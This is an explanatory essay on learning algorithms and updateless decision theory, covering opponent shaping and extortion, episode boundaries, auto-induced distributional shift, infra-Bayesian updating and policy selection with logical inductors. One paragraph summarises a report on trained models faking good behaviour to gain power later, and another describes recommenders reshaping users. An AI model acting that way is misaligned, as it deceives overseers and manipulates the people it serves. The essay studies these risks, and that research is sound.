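LOLA looks only one learning step ahead. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, instead treat the opponent's whole course of learning as a single long episode. Their method, M-FOS, trains a *meta-policy*, which chooses the policy to use in each game:

1. Both players start with new policies and play a game.
2. The opponent updates its policy by its own learning rule.
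3. The meta-policy looks at both players' previous policies and chooses M-FOS's next one.
4. After 100 such updates, M-FOS adds up its returns from all the games and uses the total to improve the meta-policy. It then starts again with a new opponent.

M-FOS works even if the opponent's learning rule is unknown or can't be differentiated. It can take a loss in early games if this teaches the opponent something that leads to higher reward later. M-FOS treats the opponent's update as an ordinary transition from one state to the next, so standard methods such as PPO can train the meta-policy. In larger games, where lists of parameters are too long to use as input, M-FOS uses past play instead.

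*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises the results of M-FOS in the prisoner's dilemma. M-FOS scored more against every other learner tested than it would have from mutual cooperation, while two M-FOS agents settled on something like tit-for-tat. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) shows that memory affects how well shaping works. In matching pennies, where one player wins 1 and the other loses 1 each round, its shaping method won 0.9 a round against a naive learner. A method without enough memory won about 0, because the opponent could change its strategy unnoticed between episodes.

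In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) derive a policy gradient that accounts for other agents learning from many noisy trials. Like M-FOS, it avoids LOLA's second derivatives, which are hard to estimate from samples. The agent reads a long history of play, which contains traces of how the others have been learning, and adapts its behaviour accordingly.

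### From reciprocity to extortion

To get more reward than mutual cooperation gives, M-FOS had to exploit its opponents. Lu and colleagues report that it rediscovered zero-determinant extortion, which Press and Dyson described in 2012. The extortioner makes cooperation worthwhile for the other player but keeps most of the gain for itself.

The reciprocity example shows how little has to change. Set b to 0, so that player 1 never cooperates after a defection, and suppose player 2 has learned to cooperate every time. The payoffs then depend only on k:

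| How often player 1 returns cooperation | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always (tit-for-tat) | −1 | −1 |
| 5 times in 7 | −0.71 | −1.57 |
| 55 per cent of the time | −0.55 | −1.9 |

Player 2 still does better than the −2 from mutual defection, so a naive learner keeps cooperating. Player 1 does best by keeping k only just above 1/2, the level at which cooperation starts to pay for player 2. A learner that accounts for the other player's response therefore has an incentive to extort. (The table is a calculation for the invented example.)

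One reply is that the other player can also learn to shape its opponent's learning. In the experiments by Foerster and colleagues, a naive learner facing LOLA got −1.54 and could have raised this to −1.04 by adopting LOLA too. Extortion also fails when both players use it, because if each returns cooperation only five times in seven, cooperation dies out and each gets −2.

This reply assumes that both sides can learn equally well, which may not be true of a person facing a trained system. Even when it is true, cooperation may depend on how the agents were trained. Lu and colleagues first paired M-FOS mostly with naive learners, then gradually replaced these with copies of M-FOS. They did this because independent learning in such games is unstable and depends heavily on where it starts.

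Another reply is that the victim could refuse. A naive learner gives in because it treats the extortioner's policy as fixed and finds the best response to it, as in repeated retraining. Lu and colleagues note that an agent that knows its opponent can change could, in principle, punish extortion instead. Refusing leaves both players with −2 for a while, but it gives the extortioner a reason to offer better terms. Like carrying out Alice's threat against Bob, refusing hurts the agent that does it and helps only if it changes what others do. Against an opponent that never changes, refusing only lowers the victim's reward, so whether it is the best policy depends on the victim's prior beliefs about whom it will meet.

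### How close is this to an updateless objective?

The performatively optimal policy has the highest expected return from the start of an episode, in an environment that responds to it. This is the updateless objective, provided the model of the environment includes every route by which others respond. In counterfactual mugging, for example, the ∇r in the formula from Basu and colleagues counts the reward on heads, even though the agent makes no choice there. (This is an application of their formula, not an example in the paper.)

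Opponent shaping is further away, because it counts only responses that arise through the other player's later learning. Suppose an agent plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. If both cooperate with probability p, each gets −2 + p, so the best policy is to cooperate. But whatever the agent does, any increase in the opponent's probability of cooperating lowers the opponent's own payoff by the same amount. The agent therefore cannot change the direction in which the opponent learns, so LOLA's extra term is zero and LOLA defects. *Partial Agency* allows for such mixed results, suggesting that learners may achieve some aspects of full agency without others.

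M-FOS looks further ahead than LOLA by treating whole policies as actions in a larger game. The opponent is then part of an ordinary environment if it reacts only to policies M-FOS has already used, but not if it predicts the meta-policy. For example, an opponent might refuse to cooperate from the start with any agent it expects to use extortion later. The meta-policy then affects the reward before M-FOS has chosen any extortionate policy, and a standard policy gradient misses this effect, just as REINFORCE does in Newcomb's problem.

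All these methods also require the learner to know how the response changes with its policy. The learner can compare the environment's reactions to several policies, or watch an opponent learn over many games. A predictor that acts only once provides neither kind of data, so the learner needs a model of it, perhaps from reading its code or from experience with similar predictors. The model has to be fairly good, because in Newcomb's problem a learner whose model captures less than half of the predictor's response will still take both boxes. The same happens to a learner whose training log omits more than half of the predictor's runs.

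## What counts as the whole policy when learning never resets?

Direct policy search, evolution strategies and opponent shaping all score a policy over a trial. Whoever designs the training decides where a trial ends, and so which rewards can count for or against an action. A trial is usually one episode, on the assumption that an episode's rewards depend only on what happens within it. If actions also affect rewards in later episodes, a learner may find the best policy for each episode while ignoring those effects.

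Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, use a game that shows this clearly. It is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past. Each round's reward depends on what the agent does now and what it did in the round before:

| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last round | 0 | 1/2 |
| Defected last round | −1 | −1/2 |

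Defecting raises the current round's reward by 1/2 and lowers the next round's by 1. If each round is its own episode, the best policy is to defect, which earns −1/2 a round, although always cooperating would earn 0. If an episode lasts ten rounds, the best policy is to cooperate nine times and defect in the last. For an agent that can't tell the rounds apart, always cooperating beats always defecting only if episodes last at least three rounds.

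The table is also Newcomb's problem in disguise. Dividing Bell and colleagues' payoffs by ten and subtracting 1 gives the same four numbers, with cooperating in place of taking one box and the agent's last action in place of the prediction. If the agent cooperates with probability p in every round, its average reward is (p − 1)/2. The slope of 1/2 is the sum of −1/2 from the present action and +1 from the previous one. With one-round episodes, REINFORCE estimates only the −1/2. An ordinary consequence of the agent's action has become a response term, just because the episode ends too soon to include it. (The comparison and these slopes are calculations, not published results.)

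*Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether trained models might fake good behaviour in order to gain power later, defines the episode as the unit of time that training directly pressures a model to optimise. This may differ from the episode written in the code. Its author thinks people are too quick to assume that a model that wants the reward it was trained on will want reward over all time. But a model might also acquire goals that reach beyond the episode and pursue reward within it only as a means to them, so the episode boundary doesn't guarantee that the model will care only about what happens inside it.

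### Why learning tends to be short-sighted

*Partial Agency* gives a reason to expect some such boundary in every learner. To learn, an agent has to do roughly the same thing many times and get feedback. Where there are no explicit episodes, theorists usually assume that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning here that the agent eventually returns to the same situations however badly it has behaved. They also tend to discount future reward. Both assumptions act as soft boundaries, because an action's effects eventually either fade or are discounted to almost nothing.

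In the comments, another researcher described a learner with no boundary. It would stand outside the universe, simulate the whole of history with the agent inside, measure how well things went, adjust the agent and run history again. Such a learner would give the policy credit for everything it affects, including other people's predictions of it. Demski agreed that this is best thought of as an idealised updateless decision theory that learns by searching for the best policy. A learner inside the world gets only fragments of history, and the commenter blamed its short-sightedness on treating those fragments as independent samples.

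Demski at first accepted this explanation, then rejected it because of *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised method of prediction that weights every computable hypothesis by its past accuracy. It doesn't assume that its data are independent, yet it still doesn't learn to make the world easier to predict. A hypothesis that gives up accuracy today to make tomorrow simpler loses weight to hypotheses that stay accurate today and benefit equally tomorrow, and the same happens among parts of a neural network. Forgetting doesn't explain this focus on immediate accuracy either, because Solomonoff induction keeps all its data.

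These thoughts led Demski to conjecture that no training set-up makes a learner eventually take every Pareto improvement in its expected rewards. He compared the problem to mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested participants to a chosen outcome, where many known results are negative.

Demski later added an argument about credit assignment. After a prediction, the right answer shows the agent which way to adjust, but after an action, the agent learns only how that action turned out and may have to work out which of many earlier actions a reward belongs to. It can use a fixed rule, such as an episode boundary, or a learned model of consequences, and Demski suspected that using a model always makes the agent somewhat short-sighted. He didn't put a high probability on this. The conjecture is also vague because he never specified what it would mean to learn to take every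 improvement, and he noted as a counterargument that systems that can modify themselves often have reason to become more consistent.

### Credit that fades with time

One commenter proposed running REINFORCE without episodes. Each time a reward arrives, the learner adjusts its policy for every action taken so far, with smaller adjustments for older actions. The commenter expected this to work to some extent, but had little confidence in the idea.

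Demski first objected that the method builds in a crude model in which rewards belong to recent actions, so an unavoidable punishment would count against whatever the agent had just been doing. He then decided that these errors should average out, because the same actions also get undeserved credit. On this reading, the fading weight reflects how much the learner cares about later reward, not an assumption about what causes what. He conceded that the method was a plausible counterexample to his claim that learning to act requires restrictive assumptions. He still had doubts about ergodicity, because the errors average out only if the agent meets similar situations repeatedly. In a revised version of his argument, he judged that the real world would take far too long to repeat itself.

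The past-self game shows how much the proposal achieves. If credit shrinks by a factor λ each round, the average update to the probability of cooperating has a slope of λ − 1/2, so the learner cooperates whenever λ is above one half. But if a predictor in Newcomb's problem reads only the agent's current probabilities, the slope stays at −5 for every λ, because no earlier draw affects what is in the box. Fading credit therefore removes the need for a sharp boundary without supplying the response term, which makes it a weak counterexample to the conjecture about Pareto improvements. It is also noisy. With λ = 0.99 and independent rewards, the credit for one action has about 50 times the variance of a single reward. (These are calculations.)

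### Does it matter who shares the world?

Another commenter thought that evolutionary algorithms, which copy and vary the models that score best, would find improvements that gradient methods miss. In his example, a model has to guess random labels, so nothing it does can improve its score on that question. But if one of its parameters is large, its guesses change the world in a way that makes the next question easier. Gradient descent would not increase this parameter, but he argued that evolution would, because models with a large value would do better on the next question.

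Demski replied that every model in the population would get the easier question, even those that had done nothing to bring it about. The commenter agreed, called his example confused, and withdrew it.

The reply works because all the models share one world. If each had its own copy, only the models that made the next question easier would benefit, and selection would favour them. The commenter's conclusion may hold in that set-up, though it isn't the one he described. Demski also objected that separate copies require an environment someone can simulate or restart. A robot that learns while doing its job has only one world and can't restart it.

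### Searching every computable policy

If restarts are available, there is almost no limit to what comparing policies can achieve in principle. Glasmachers and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Optimal Direct Policy Search*, describe an algorithm that tries every policy a computer program can express. It never models the environment, unlike AIXI, a well-known idealised agent that considers every computable model and plans with the results. In its nth round, the algorithm

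1. takes the first N programs from a list of all possible programs;
2. lets each program control the agent for E episodes, with at most C steps of computation per action;
3. finds the program with the highest average score;
4. uses that program for X further episodes.

All four numbers grow without limit from round to round. E has to grow faster than N, so that a bad program is unlikely to get the highest average by luck. If an episode's score has a variance of at most σ², the chance that any of the N averages is wrong by δ or more is at most Nσ²/(Eδ²). X has to grow faster than N × E, so that testing takes up a shrinking share of the time. Under these conditions, the learner's average score converges to the best that computable policies can achieve.

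Glasmachers and Schmidhuber tested a restricted version of the algorithm on a maze of 49 states, where the agent observes one bit at a time and its actions have the opposite effect 30 per cent of the time. The best policy needs only the last three observations and was number 128 on their list. The algorithm added ten policies per round, so it first tried this policy in round 13, but it picked the policy reliably only from about round 20, when the averages had become accurate enough. By then each round used about 12,200 test episodes (calculated from their settings, assuming a natural logarithm). Glasmachers and Schmidhuber do not claim that the algorithm is practical.

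Their environments are ordinary ones that respond only to actions. The proof, though, uses little more than the fact that repeated episodes give a fair estimate of a policy's average score. It should therefore also cover a predictor that reads each candidate's action probabilities before its trial, in which case the search would find one-boxing. (This extension is an inference.)

The hardest condition to meet is that trials must repeat. Every policy must finish its episode in a finite time on average, and the next episode must start afresh from the same range of situations. If program 3 breaks the robot, program 4 can't be tested fairly, however many more trials are run.

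Schmidhuber earlier worked on a learner that needs no resets and whose policy decides when to evaluate recent changes. If the average reward since a change is below the lifetime average, the learner undoes the change. Demski considers this progress, but gives a simple case in which it fails. Suppose every reward is 1 lower than it would have been a step earlier. Recent rewards soon fall below the lifetime average whatever the agent does, so the learner keeps undoing good changes along with bad ones.

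### How an outer loop moves the boundary

Krueger and colleagues built their game to test whether a learner meant to optimise only immediate results would do so. Their concern was *auto-induced distributional shift*, in which an algorithm changes the data it will later receive. For example, a news recommender can become more accurate by predicting clicks better or by driving away users who are hard to predict. Designers often hope to prevent the system from pursuing the second option by training it only on immediate results. In the game, defecting indicates that the learner is not exploiting its influence on the future, so Krueger and colleagues count it as failing if it mostly cooperates.

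Their basic learner, REINFORCE with a discount factor of 0 and one adjustable parameter, almost always learned to defect. They then added *population-based training* (PBT), a method for tuning settings such as the learning rate. PBT trains many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. After every interval of T steps, it overwrites the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent and slightly changes every learner's settings. In this experiment, PBT ranked the learners by their reward on the last step of the interval.

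Krueger and colleagues tried PBT with populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners. The learners often cooperated, especially when populations were large and intervals were short. A large population is more likely to include a learner that cooperates a lot, and frequent copying lets its policy spread. PBT did not change the rewards or the discount factor, but it made the episode longer in the sense used in *Scheming AIs*, because training now selected for the effects of earlier rounds.

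This happened even with T = 1, when PBT uses only a single reward, and the reason is less obvious. Krueger and colleagues suggest that PBT also exploits a correlation, since a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too and so tends to be better off. In their example, five learners all cooperate and earn 0 until one starts to defect. The defector earns 1/2 at first, so PBT copies it over a second learner. In the next round, the original defector earns −1/2 and the copy earns 1/2, so PBT overwrites the original with the copy. If we continue the example by hand, both defectors then earn −1/2 while the three cooperators still earn 0, and PBT replaces both defectors within a few rounds.

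To separate the two explanations, they tested one learner with only the longer horizon and another with only the correlation:

| Learner | Without the remedy | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE with PBT as the outer loop | Often cooperates, even when T = 1 | Close to the basic learner, but up to 20 per cent cooperation with 10 learners and T = 1 |
| REINFORCE with a second REINFORCE as the outer loop | Cooperates only when T is above 1 | Mostly defects |
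| Q-learning with no outer loop | Mostly cooperates in 10 of 30 runs | Never mostly cooperates |

The Q-learning agent learned to cooperate only when it began with an invented memory of a bad experience with defecting and with a first round that followed cooperation. Without this start, it always learned to defect. Once cooperation had taken hold, it persisted in runs of 50,000 steps, and the estimates for both actions stayed near −0.07. A calculation from these estimates and the reward table implies that about 93 per cent of cooperative rounds followed cooperation, compared with 43 per cent of rounds in which the agent defected. An ε-greedy learner can keep returning to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem for much the same reason.

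A second test used prediction instead of reward. The learner had to predict two random quantities that both averaged zero, so its best guess was zero for each. Guessing above 0.5 for one of them made the other perfectly predictable in the next step. The basic learner gave its best guess, while PBT with large populations often produced learners that sacrificed accuracy in the current step to make the next one easier.

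Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and they came back more often if they liked what they were shown. Over 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, PBT improved accuracy faster, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. Usually only one type of user was left after a few hundred steps. PBT caused extra shift only among recommenders with accuracy above 60 per cent. At low accuracy, it caused less shift than ordinary training. The simulation was crude, and its designers built in the feedback. It shows that an outer loop can strengthen such feedback, but not how often this happens in real products.

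### Taking away the return on an investment

The remedy in the table is *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after it acts. If there are more learners than steps in an interval, no learner returns to the same copy before the next round of selection. A learner that cooperates therefore leaves the benefit to the next learner, which scores higher than the cooperator, and PBT stops favouring cooperation. Swapping recreates the shared world of Demski's reply about evolution.

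Context swapping did not work for the recommenders. With PBT it had no significant effect on how much the users changed, and without PBT it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the groups of users become different from one another, so what a recommender learns from one group may be wrong for the next.

Someone who wants an updateless learner would reverse the verdicts in these tests. Cooperating is the better policy in the past-self game, and PBT often found it when the basic learner did not. PBT did so because each learner kept its own copy of the world long enough to receive the results of its own policy.

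### Judging a learner that gets no second trial

An agent that learns throughout its life in a single world has no parallel copies and no resets. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) argue that much of the standard theory does not apply to such an agent. Without resets, nobody can estimate a policy's expected return by running it repeatedly from the same start. They also think it is misguided to aim for one best policy, because learning would end once the agent reached it.

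They propose to judge the agent by *deviation regret*. A deviation is a systematic change to the agent's behaviour, such as replacing whatever policy it would choose with one fixed policy. At each time t, let h_t be the agent's history so far and G_t the discounted reward over the next H steps. The regret for a deviation φ is the average over all t of

E[ G_t | φ, h_t ] − E[ G_t | h_t ].

A learner is good if its regret shrinks to zero for every deviation on some chosen list. If the agent acts randomly enough, it can estimate this regret from its own experience by giving more weight to the times it acted as the deviation would have.

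This replaces a fixed boundary with a window that moves with the agent, but the answer still depends on the window's length. Take an agent that always cooperates in the past-self game, with γ = 0.9. If the window covers the present round and the next, switching to permanent defection gains 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05, so the agent has a small regret for cooperating. If the window also covers a third round, switching leads to a calculated loss of 0.355.

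Deviation regret takes the history h_t as given, however long the window is. Bowling and Elelimy point out that past rewards are the same with or without the deviation, so they cancel. An updateless objective doesn't take the history as given, because an agent with a different policy might have had a different history. Bowling and Elelimy also discuss an alternative standard, *policy regret*, which includes how a deviation would have changed the situations the agent met. In some repeated games, an agent that eliminates regret about fixed policies also eliminates policy regret, but this isn't true in general.

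Bowling and Elelimy chose deviation regret because the agent can measure it. They accept that it is hard to compare between agents with different policies, because those agents end up in different situations. Policy regret would allow the comparison, but it requires knowing what would have happened if the agent had followed another policy all along. An agent with a single history has no record of that, so it would have to rely on a model.

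## Can an agent learn from observations and still follow the policy it would have chosen beforehand?

An agent that relies on a model of the world has to learn that model from experience, so its beliefs must change with its observations. When an ordinary Bayesian agent updates its beliefs, it stops counting reward on the branches that its observations have ruled out. This is why it refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging once it has seen tails.

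An agent could avoid the conflict by choosing a complete policy from its prior and never updating. Its learning would then be built into the policy, as in Dai's urn example, where the best rule gives a different answer after each draw. But there are usually too many policies to compare. An agent that makes ten decisions, with two possible actions each time and one of two observations in between, has 1,023 sequences of observations to plan for and about 10^308 deterministic policies. Working out each decision as it comes up would take far less computation, but to do that without departing from the best plan, the agent has to keep some record of the branches it did not end up in.

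The prior is another difficulty. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that an agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the agent. No hypothesis can therefore fully describe a world that contains the agent, but Bayesian guarantees usually assume that one of the hypotheses is true. Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism* to avoid this assumption. adamShimi, who wrote an introduction to the theory, describes it as groundwork for a theory of reinforcement learning in which updates do not throw away useful information.

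### An update with an offset

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be incomplete. It might give the odds of a coin toss but leave open how a stranger will behave. Formally, it is a set of probability distributions, and the agent doesn't assign probabilities to the distributions themselves. Economists call this lack of probabilities *Knightian uncertainty*. The agent values each policy by its lowest expected return under any distribution in the set, and chooses the policy with the highest value.

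An agent that updates on what it observes and then picks the action with the best worst case can depart from the policy it would have chosen beforehand by the same rule, even when nobody predicts its behaviour. In an invented example, a stranger is either friendly or unfriendly, and the agent has no probability for either. A fair coin is tossed. On heads, the agent gets 10 if the stranger is friendly and nothing otherwise. On tails, it can take a safe 2 or make a bet that pays 6 if the stranger is unfriendly and nothing otherwise.

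| Policy on tails | Friendly | Unfriendly | Worst case before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | 5 + 0 = 5 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 3 |
| Safe | 5 + 1 = 6 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |

Before the toss, the agent plans to bet, because the bet pays off in the case where heads would have earned it nothing. If it then sees tails and ignores what it would have earned on heads, the bet earns 0 in the worst case and the safe option earns 2, so it takes the safe option instead of following its plan.

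Infra-Bayesianism avoids this by replacing probability distributions with *affine measures*. As Aryal and colleagues set it out, an affine measure is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a scale factor and b is a number called the offset. It gives a return f the value

λ · E_μ[f] + b.

Suppose the agent makes an observation. Let L be 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for all others, and let g be the return. The update is

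(λμ, b) → ( λμL, b + λ · E_μ[(1 − L) g] ).

The first part keeps only the histories that fit the observation, without rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1. The second part adds the expected return on the excluded histories to the offset. In the example, seeing tails leaves both measures with a scale of one half. The friendly measure has an offset of 5 and the unfriendly one has 0. In the worst case, the bet is still worth 3 and the safe option is worth 1, so the agent keeps to its plan.

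### Counterfactual mugging after tails

In counterfactual mugging, Omega's payment depends on the policy, so the simplest approach is to give each policy its own measure. After tails, the loss of 100 has a weight of one half, so paying is worth −50 plus an offset of 5,000, or 4,950, while refusing is worth 0 plus an offset of 0. The agent therefore pays, even though it knows the coin came up tails.

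The agent has to calculate the offset separately for each policy it considers, which is easy to get wrong. An agent that expected to pay might calculate an offset of 5,000 once and add it to both options. It would then compare 4,950 for paying with 5,000 for refusing, and refuse.

The complete update rule also rescales the result so that a return of 0 is worth 0 and a return of 1 is worth 1. If the set has only one member, this step subtracts the entire offset and divides by the probability of the observation, so the rule becomes ordinary Bayesian updating. An agent that rescaled each policy's measure separately would again value paying at −100 and refusing at 0.

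The offset survives if both of Omega's possible predictions belong to the same set. To make this work, the hypothesis gives the agent an enormous reward, say 1,000,000, whenever its action on tails contradicts the prediction. The worst case then never falls on a false prediction. Infra-Bayesians call this device the Nirvana trick. After tails, before rescaling, the values are:

| | Omega predicted "pay" | Omega predicted "refuse" | Worst case |
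|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −50 + 5,000 | 500,000 + 0 | 4,950 |
| Refuse | 500,000 + 5,000 | 0 + 0 | 0 |

Rescaling now treats both policies alike, so it cannot change the choice. Without the offsets, the worst cases would be −50 and 0, and the agent would refuse. (These values are calculated from the update rule and the payoffs.)

Kosoy said in an AXRP interview that infra-Bayesianism basically solves Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and similar puzzles. The calculation supports this for an agent whose hypothesis already describes Omega's rule, because the update carries the 5,000 forward from that hypothesis. If the agent had never considered such a rule, the update would have no 5,000 to carry forward.

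### What the first implementation tested

Aryal and colleagues describe their agent as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner, for problems with one state and finitely many outcomes. It stores each set of affine measures as a list of its corners, which is enough because the update never creates new ones. In each round, the agent

1. goes through a finite list of candidate policies, including ones that randomise, and finds the worst-case value of each;
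2. picks the policy with the highest worst-case value and draws an action from it;
3. passes both the policy and the action to the environment;
4. observes the result and updates its set.

In their test on Newcomb's problem, with boxes worth 10 and 1, suppose the agent takes one box with probability p and the predictor has accuracy α. The opaque box is then full with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The expected return is therefore

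10(1 − α) + 1 + p(20α − 11).

The expected reward rises with p when α is above 0.55 and falls when α is below it, which is why the agent switched to one-boxing at that accuracy. At 0.55, every policy has an expected reward of 5.5.

The worst-case rule did not affect this result, because the agent knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, and the rule matters only under uncertainty. The agent one-boxed because it compared policies while letting the contents of the box depend on the policy. An agent that maximised ordinary expected return over the same list of policies would have made the same choices.

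The other experiments do involve uncertainty. In the first, the agent had a single affine measure and made exactly the same choices as an ordinary Bayesian agent on four two-armed bandits. In the second, the chance of a reward could change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It would keep doing so however often the first arm gave more reward, because its hypothesis allows an adversary to change the odds at any time. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one extreme combination of odds. The paper acknowledges that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have pulled the second arm.

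The third experiment shows how much reward an agent gives up by being cautious. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm is the 0.7 arm, but none for whether the world is risky. Regret is how much less reward an agent gets than it would under the best policy chosen with full knowledge of the world.

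| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99 per cent | Bayesian that expects 99 per cent | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99 per cent | Bayesian that expects 1 per cent | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1 per cent | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1 per cent | Bayesian that expects 1 per cent | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the disaster that a badly wrong prior causes, but when nearly all worlds are safe, its median regret is about 100 times that of a Bayesian with the right prior. The figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe per pull of the trapped arm. If those were the settings, then in a typical safe world the agent pulled the better arm once, learned that it gives rewards more often, and still avoided it for the other 99 rounds.

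On the same assumptions, the trap costs 10 per pull on average and the better arm gains 0.4, so avoiding that arm is right if the probability of a risky world is above 4 per cent. A Bayesian who started with a probability of 5 per cent would have been cautious too. The experiment therefore supports worst-case choice mainly where a designer cannot tell whether a risk is nearer to 1 per cent or 99. (The inferences about run length and thresholds are calculations from the published table.)

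### Updating between episodes

A more general way to combine learning with whole-policy choice is to update only between episodes. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) treats the choice of a policy for a whole episode as a single decision and the resulting trajectory as a single observation. Each of the agent's models assigns every policy a set of possible distributions over trajectories. In each episode, the environment may use any distribution from the chosen policy's set, and its selection can depend on everything that has happened so far.

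An agent like this never re-plans halfway through an episode. If every episode of counterfactual mugging has a new coin toss, the agent compares "pay" with "refuse" by what they earn over both sides of the coin, and what it learns in one episode only affects its choice for the next. (This application is an inference.)

Appel and Kosoy measure regret against the reward that a true model guarantees. For any true model, they find the policy with the best worst case and compare the agent's total reward with earning that worst-case amount in every episode. Several incomplete models can be true at once, and an agent with low regret earns about as much as the highest of their guarantees. Their algorithm weighs the reward expected from a policy against what trying it would reveal about which models are true. Its predictions come from a simulated betting market with one bettor for each model, plus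 a pessimistic bettor that makes money whenever the market's prediction of reward is too high.

For episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, they prove that regret over T episodes grows no faster than

H √(S³AT),

apart from logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound was H² (SAT²)^(1/3). Average regret per episode thus shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes instead of the cube root, so cutting it to a tenth takes about 100 times as many episodes instead of 1,000 times.

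The improvement may appear only after many episodes. Part of the difference in H comes from a stricter assumption about the size of rewards. After adjusting for that assumption, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower only when T exceeds S⁷A, which is 20 million episodes for ten states and two actions. The algorithm is also computationally inefficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one could achieve a similar bound.

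This bound also doesn't cover Newcomb's problem. It applies to *robust Markov decision processes*, in which the state and action determine the set of possible next outcomes. Under such a hypothesis, the predictor may fill the box or leave it empty, whatever the agent's policy. If that box holds 10 when full and the other always holds 1, the best guaranteed return is 1, from taking both. The general framework allows a model in which the box is full whenever the agent has selected a one-boxing policy. However, a learner would need such a model among its hypotheses, and the predictor would have to know which policy the learner had selected.

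### When thinking is also updating

An agent can also learn by thinking. Suppose Omega checks whether the trillionth digit of π is odd instead of tossing a coin. An agent that computes the digit before choosing a policy knows the result without having observed anything, and it has no more reason to pay than one that has seen tails. It will pay only if it chooses its policy before computing the digit.

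Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposed a way to do this with a *logical inductor*. This is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market in which programs bet on them. The longer it runs, the better its probabilities become. If the agent has time for n steps of the market, it

1. runs the market for a much shorter time f(n), such as the logarithm of n;
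2. uses these early beliefs to choose the policy with the highest expected utility, where a policy is a program that takes the market's later beliefs as input and returns an action;
3. runs the market for the full n steps, gives the results to the chosen program, and takes the action it returns.

The agent can use everything it learns later, but only in the way the early policy specifies. If the digit of π is too hard for the early market to work out, a program that pays Omega has higher expected utility than one that refuses, so the agent pays even after it has worked out the digit.

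The method also helps an agent that can out-think its predictor. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem has less computing time than the agent, the agent can work out what is in the opaque box before it chooses. Using that knowledge, it would take both boxes, and even a weak predictor could foresee this. If the agent instead selects its policy early enough for the predictor to follow the selection, its best policy is to predictably take one box.

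In XOR blackmail, another problem that Demski considers, early selection leads the agent to refuse. A predictor knows whether a rare disaster has struck the agent's property. It sends a letter asking for money if exactly one of two things is true: the disaster has happened, or the agent would pay on receiving the letter. Suppose the disaster has a probability of 1 per cent and the letter asks for 1,000 dollars. With a policy of paying, the agent gets the letter 99 per cent of the time and loses 990 dollars on average. With a policy of refusing, it loses nothing to the predictor, and the disaster is equally likely either way. An evidential agent that has just received the letter would pay, because paying is then evidence that the disaster has not happened. (The figures are invented.)

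Demski calls the method a dirty hack that happens to solve more problems than any other he knew of. It fails on a problem called Troll Bridge, a finding he credits largely to ideas from another researcher, Sam. The agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 5 for staying where it is. A troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses as a random experiment, which leaves it with 0. According to a proof sketch in the post, an agent using any function f that keeps growing would eventually prove that crossing leads to 0, and would then never cross on purpose. Christiano doubted the argument in the comments, and Demski agreed that it needed a more careful check.

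### How early is early enough?

The method works only if the agent chooses f well. If f grows slowly, the agent can behave updatelessly about easier calculations, but it chooses its policy using cruder beliefs. Demski gives no rule for setting f and regards the trade-off as real.

Ignorance about ordinary facts need not do much harm, because a policy can depend on what the agent learns later. An agent that does not yet know whether a man claiming to be Omega is honest can adopt the policy "pay if it turns out that he is". The danger comes from possibilities that the agent's early beliefs give weight to but later knowledge would have ruled out.

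Suppose the early market gives a probability of 2 per cent to a false statement of arithmetic. In a world where the statement was true, some being would pay the agent 10,000 for having a policy of giving up 100 whenever it is false. By the early beliefs, this policy is worth 0.02 × 10,000 − 0.98 × 100 = 102, so the agent adopts it. It later proves that the statement is false, which means that such a world could never have existed, and it gives up the 100 anyway. Had it thought a little longer and lowered the probability to 0.5 per cent, the policy would have been worth −49.5. (The example is invented.)

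In a reply to a comment, Demski describes a more worrying form of this problem. An AI system that is too updateless could hand control to entities that its designers do not think exist, while one that is not updateless enough could miss chances to cooperate with others who reason as it does.

Early estimates also mislead an agent that compares many policies. If 1,000 policies are equally good and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 3.2 too high on average. Demski therefore lets the list of policies grow slowly enough for traders in the market to bet against such overestimates.

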